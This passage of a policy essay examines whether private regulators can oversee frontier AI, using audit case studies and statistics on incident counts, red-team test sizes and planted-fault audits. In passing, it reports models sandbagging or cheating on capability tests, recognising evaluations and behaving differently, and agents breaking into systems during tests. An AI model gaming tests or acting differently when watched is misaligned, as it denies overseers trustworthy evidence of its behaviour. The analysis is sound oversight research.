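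One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed. Employers may have kept bad results private or stopped using the tools, so the lack of published failures doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, but it would give customers who want a pass a reason to choose that firm.

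#### What the State Comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law by fining employers $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

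The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department mostly waited for complaints, yet when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence of how many employers were complying.

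If all 17 problems were real, the department had found about 6 per cent of them. In Bova and colleagues' model, a government that finds so few failures would have to pay private regulators about 17 times the cost of good testing to make good testing worthwhile.

The department had warned that it was the wrong body for the job. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources. These limits explain only part of the failure. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the city's technology office had agreed to provide technical help, but the department did not consistently ask for it.

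The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It also has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and tells companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, so a first round of fines would be a significant change. Better enforcement would not supply the missing data or the missing threshold, however.

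Connecticut's rules on hiring software, which start in October 2027, draw on New York's law but require notices to applicants and employees rather than bias audits. In discrimination cases, a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias. This gives employers some reason to order a useful test, since a plaintiff's lawyer will look for faults in the test.

### Shared audits of medical devices

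Hadfield and Clark also cite successes, including private certification of medical device makers. The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer use one audit to meet requirements in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The program comes close to their idea of a private regulator with licences in several countries, although its auditors check compliance with each country's rules rather than writing their own.

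The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, as PIP did, but supervision of the auditor is much stronger. The five countries' regulators assess the auditing firms together and watch some of their audits. Auditors grade each breach on a common scale from 1 to 5, raising the grade for repeat breaches. They must report the most serious findings to the regulators within five working days, so a manufacturer cannot hide them by changing auditor. Governments can also still inspect factories themselves.

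TÜV Rheinland's North American company is one of the approved auditors. So if the programme works better than the old European system did, the rules and supervision are a more likely reason than better firms.

Manufacturers' willingness to join is weak evidence that the audit makes patients safer, because they have an obvious reason to prefer one audit to five. Canada made the audit compulsory in 2019, and comparing recalls and injury reports before and after that date would be more informative, though new devices and better reporting would also affect the numbers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute presents device certification as a success without giving results of this kind, but the design alone only justifies calling it promising.

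### Legal services in England and Wales

Hadfield and Clark's other example of success is the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, though they have also criticised it for its lack of competition. Lawyers pay for their regulators through annual fees. The Legal Services Board, the public body that supervises those regulators, can give them directions, fine them or recommend that the government cancel their approval.

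The reform that created the board also let non-lawyers own law firms. A survey published in 2015 found that firms with the new kind of ownership were more likely than other solicitors' firms to introduce new services, though some of them were probably more inventive to begin with. In 2016, however, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the market was not working well for individuals and small businesses, mainly because they could not easily compare prices and quality.

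The law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. A review commissioned by the board found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately or effectively, and the board took enforcement action against the authority. The public supervisor examined a regulator's work and responded, as Hadfield and Clark would want, but only after the money had gone. Clients could still claim on a compensation fund that solicitors pay into, which is similar to Friedman's shared liability for AI developers.

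### Conditions that recur

Firms paid their own overseers in both the device programme and the scandals, so payment alone does not explain why oversight succeeded in one and failed in the others. The Gujarat and emissions-testing studies are better evidence on the effect of payment because they compare similar auditors under different conditions.

The failures are more alike on the second question, who checked the overseer. In each case the supervisor mostly saw what a private party chose to show it. The SEC could not review rating methods, the FAA lacked staff and information, and New York's department did not know enough to recognise a bad audit. PIP's certifier relied on visits that its client could prepare for. By contrast, the device regulators watch auditors at work, and the engineers in Gujarat took their own readings.

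Penalties were weak partly because they came late. S&P, Boeing and TÜV Rheinland still do the kind of work that they or their staff did badly, and each would have been hard to replace.

Six cases are too few to show how often private oversight fails, and these were not chosen at random. Most are famous because something went wrong. Successes, such as a certifier persuading a manufacturer to replace a faulty valve, don't lead to public inquiries. A fair estimate of the failure rate would need to count all the products that private overseers approved, including the safe ones.

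Even the scandals look different when more of their history is included. Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up far better than the mortgage ratings. Corporate bonds were familiar and thousands of companies issued them, whereas mortgage securities were less familiar and a few banks brought the agencies most of that business. Frontier AI is closer to the mortgage case on both counts. Boeing employees were also acting for the FAA during one of the safest periods in the history of flying. Between February 2009 and January 2025, American passenger airlines had no accident that killed more than one person.

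Public regulators fail as well. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The SEC received repeated, detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud over 16 years and did not uncover it.

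New York City's buildings department, a public body with its own inspectors, had a similar problem to the department that enforces the bias-audit law. State auditors visited 43 construction sites in the summer of 2021 and found many cases where the buildings department had not followed up on known safety problems, Construction Dive reported. The department replied that it could not act on possible violations the auditors saw because none of its own staff had been there. In both cases, the State Comptroller exposed the failure by sending people to look at what each department was supposed to be checking.

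## Measuring whether private oversight makes frontier AI safer

An engineer in Gujarat could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney. Private regulators of frontier AI would be harder to check. In a regulatory market, the government grants and revokes their licences according to their clients' results, but the results that matter most are disasters that may not happen for decades, if ever. Officials therefore have almost no data on whether a regulator is preventing them.

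### What a clean record proves

Suppose each developer has the same chance, *p*, of causing a disaster in any year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance that *n* developer-years pass without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* × *p* is about 3, so after *n* disaster-free developer-years an observer can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

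If officials watch five developers for ten years and see no disaster, they can conclude only that each developer's yearly chance of causing one is below about 3/50, or 6 per cent. At 6 per cent, there would be a 27 per cent chance each year that at least one of the five caused a disaster. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 developer-years without a disaster, or 600 years with five developers.

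The true rate may be far below the bound. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, on fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, warns that we cannot infer the actual size of a risk from a bound on it. It proposes asking whether we would still go ahead if the risk were as large as the bound allows. If the bound is 6 per cent, hardly anyone would go ahead.

Officials could not rank two regulators this way either. Suppose each regulator oversees three developers for ten years, and each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year under the first regulator and a 1 in 100 chance under the second. There is a 72 per cent chance that neither group of clients has a disaster, so the government would probably see two perfect records even though one group is ten times as dangerous.

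Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat every year as a repeat of the same trial. Developers keep replacing their models, giving them new tools and finding new users, so a safe 2026 is weak evidence that 2030 will be safe. Aviation regulators also want failure rates too low to observe, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that nobody has measured this rate, and that it is a target engineers must argue their design meets. AI developers can't yet make a similar argument, because they lack base rates (as do insurers), stable systems and a manageable list of the ways a model can fail.

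### Counting incidents and near misses

Smaller failures, such as an agent breaking into a computer it had no permission to use, are common enough to count. Suppose one regulator's clients report 40 incidents over two years, while a similar group under another regulator reports 20. If both groups had the same underlying rate, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

But the gap could also mean that one regulator looks harder for incidents. A developer can lower its incident count by monitoring less or by classifying incidents as routine bugs, and a regulator that wants a good record has little reason to object. Testing can also cause incidents. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, and the Hugging Face break-in also involved agents taking a test. A government that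 ranked regulators by incident count would penalise the ones that tested most.

The incident count may also rise under a good regulator. Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. Nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each disaster, or whether the same precautions prevent both. Incident reports are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for scoring regulators. The government should punish a developer much more severely for hiding an incident than for reporting one.

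### Testing capabilities and safeguards

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can correct a mistake in a plan for growing a pathogen. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the public version. Officials can run both before anyone is hurt, but neither measures how many people will try to misuse the model or whether they would succeed.

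A developer can game a capability test by training its model to do badly on the test's questions while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. It can game a safeguard test by blocking the specific attacks that testers used last time. An auditor who wants a clean report can choose easy questions or hire mediocre attackers.

Recent research gives little support for treating the scores as measures of safety. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers still struggle to design tests that predict a model's behavior in real settings or its worst failures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that tests of AI agents give a rough indication, but that researchers overstate their precision and validity. This is a scientific weakness when academics compare models, and the paper calls it a "governance failure" when officials use the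 same tests to certify safety. Scores can be too high or too low. The AI Security Institute has caught models cheating in its capability tests and regards the number it caught as a minimum.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many test questions a safety claim requires. The table shows the probability that a model passes with no harmful answers, for different true rates of harmful answers.

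| True rate of harmful answers | 520 questions | 2,100 questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90.5% | 37% |

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful requests, and the largest set Kaur reviewed has 2,100. These sets are large enough to measure common harms but far too small for rare ones. In Connecticut, an organisation that promised no more than one harmful reply in 1,000 conversations about suicide would need about 3,000 test conversations, all without a harmful reply, to support that promise. For a promise of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

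Those figures assume that the questions are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request. If 520 questions came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers in a family, they would give only about as much information as 150 independent questions. An auditor could therefore make a test look more thorough by rewording old questions.

Skilled attackers can find failures much faster than random testing can. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) searched for the situations most likely to make a simulated car and walking robot fail. The search found failures with 198 times fewer trials than random testing in one case and 3,100 times fewer in the other. When skilled attackers find no failures, the value of that result depends on how well they can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

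Suppose officials think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a team tries to break it and fails. If the team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50 to 10 per cent. If it breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, the chance falls only to 40 per cent. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and almost no laboratory reports its own. Kaur also warns against counting every message in an attack as a separate trial, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run only one.

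Safeguards have improved by this kind of measure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The added time would stop many casual users, but a terrorist group with some technical skill could spend months trying.

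### Testing the regulators

A government can also measure a private regulator's work directly by repeating some of its audits to see whether the findings hold up. But once regulators learn which methods officials use, they can copy those and neglect everything else. Agreement with the government would then rise without making any model safer. *Measurement Without Validity* argues similarly that agreement among graders matters little if the test doesn't measure what the law requires.

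The government also has to be able to test safely. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the August incident and could not resume most testing until around the start of October. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Tighter controls on that access should prevent some accidents but may also make the tests less realistic.

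Planting faults in AI models and counting how many each regulator finds is a better way to rank regulators than waiting decades for a disaster, because officials could get results from one exercise. If one regulator found 40 of 50 planted faults and another found 25, a gap that large would arise by luck less than one time in a hundred if they were equally skilled. Officials should also include some copies with no planted faults, because otherwise a regulator that raised an alarm about every model would get a perfect score.

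Kaur recommends a similar check, in which testers attack a model already known to have the dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute has used an "auditing game" to compare ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose, so planting at least one kind of fault is already practical. Developers could undermine the exercise by telling a friendly regulator where to look.

### Certificates for models that recognise tests

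Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that models, including Chinese ones, increasingly detect when they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models occasionally change their behaviour in response. A certificate based on tests may therefore describe how a model behaves during tests, while customers and judges want to know how it behaves in use.

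Officials can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because scores can be too low as well as too high. Hsu and Arnesen studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that includes controlling robots, one model acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. But suspicion did not appear to have a systematic effect on outcomes, so that gap is hard to interpret.

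*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that auditors should narrow their claims once they know that testing affects a model's behaviour. A certificate might then state that a model refused 500 dangerous requests under specified test conditions, without guaranteeing that it would refuse them elsewhere. This narrower claim would be more honest but less useful to a developer seeking customers or protection in court.

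Competition could discourage private regulators from admitting that their tests are inconclusive. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often wrote that it was being evaluated. A private regulator that reached the same conclusion would have to refuse a certificate, and the developer could go to a rival willing to issue one. If the government repeated the audit, it might not expose the rival's mistake, since the model could detect that test too. The best remedy is probably to compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. A private regulator would need access to those records and strict rules to protect users' privacy.

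### What Connecticut could learn by 2028

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection must evaluate its own pilot by the end of 2028. A University of Connecticut institute helps with the evaluation and adds some independence, because it must design the criteria and methods and send the results to the legislature by 31 January 2029.

The Connecticut General Assembly suggested criteria for evaluating the pilot but did not make them compulsory. They include how many companies took part, how the pilot affected innovation and economic growth, whether the verification standards were effective and whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm. Meeting those targets may not show that safety improved, because the verification organisations propose them and could choose easy ones.

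The evaluation will also have very little data on serious harm. Suppose five organisations each verify four models and follow them for an average of nine months before the evaluation. That would give the state 15 model-years of data. If no verified model caused a disaster, the rule of three would put the yearly rate of disasters per model below about 20 per cent.

Comparing verified models with unverified ones would not show whether verification reduces harm, because participation is voluntary. Developers that are already careful have the least to fear from verification and may be more likely to apply, so verified models might do less harm even if verification achieved nothing. If more developers applied than the verification organisations could handle at once, the state could reduce this bias by choosing at random which models to verify first and comparing them with those still waiting.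 This comparison would require enough applicants and would work best for common problems, such as bad advice from consumer chatbots.

The consumer protection commissioner already has some of the powers needed to improve the evidence. Verification organisations must share data in whatever form the commissioner prescribes, and applicants must provide any additional information he requires. He could use these powers to make all five organisations report incidents in the same way and disclose how many models they refused to verify. He could also ask applicants how they performed on a common set of planted faults.

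With data like these, the evaluation could show what verification costs, which common harms the organisations detect and whether they ever refuse a paying client, but not whether the pilot makes a frontier disaster less likely. The pilot continues until March 2031, so the state could collect more than two further years of data, but the Act does not require a second evaluation.

### Whether public regulators would do better

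Supporters of private oversight can rightly reply that public regulators face the same statistical problem. A federal agency that supervised five developers through ten clean years would have the same 6 per cent bound, and its red team would need as many test questions as a private one. Nobody can yet prove that either kind of oversight prevents AI disasters, so the lack of proof is not by itself a reason to prefer public oversight.

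A regulatory market depends more on measurement than conventional regulation does. A public agency can require a precaution because its experts think it prudent, even if they can't measure its effect. In a regulatory market, the government leaves those decisions to private regulators, who compete for clients, and relies on measured results to keep them strict.

Tests with planted weaknesses give defenders of regulatory markets a stronger argument. A government could plant weaknesses in a set of models, give the same models to three private regulators, and license only those that found enough of them. It could test its own inspectors the same way, but it would have no rivals to compare them with and would find them harder to replace. These tests could work reasonably well for safeguards against known kinds of misuse. They would work much less well for loss of control, because officials don't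 yet know which weaknesses to plant. For that danger, a public agency that can delay a release on its experts' judgment has a clear advantage over a regulator whose licence depends on a test score.
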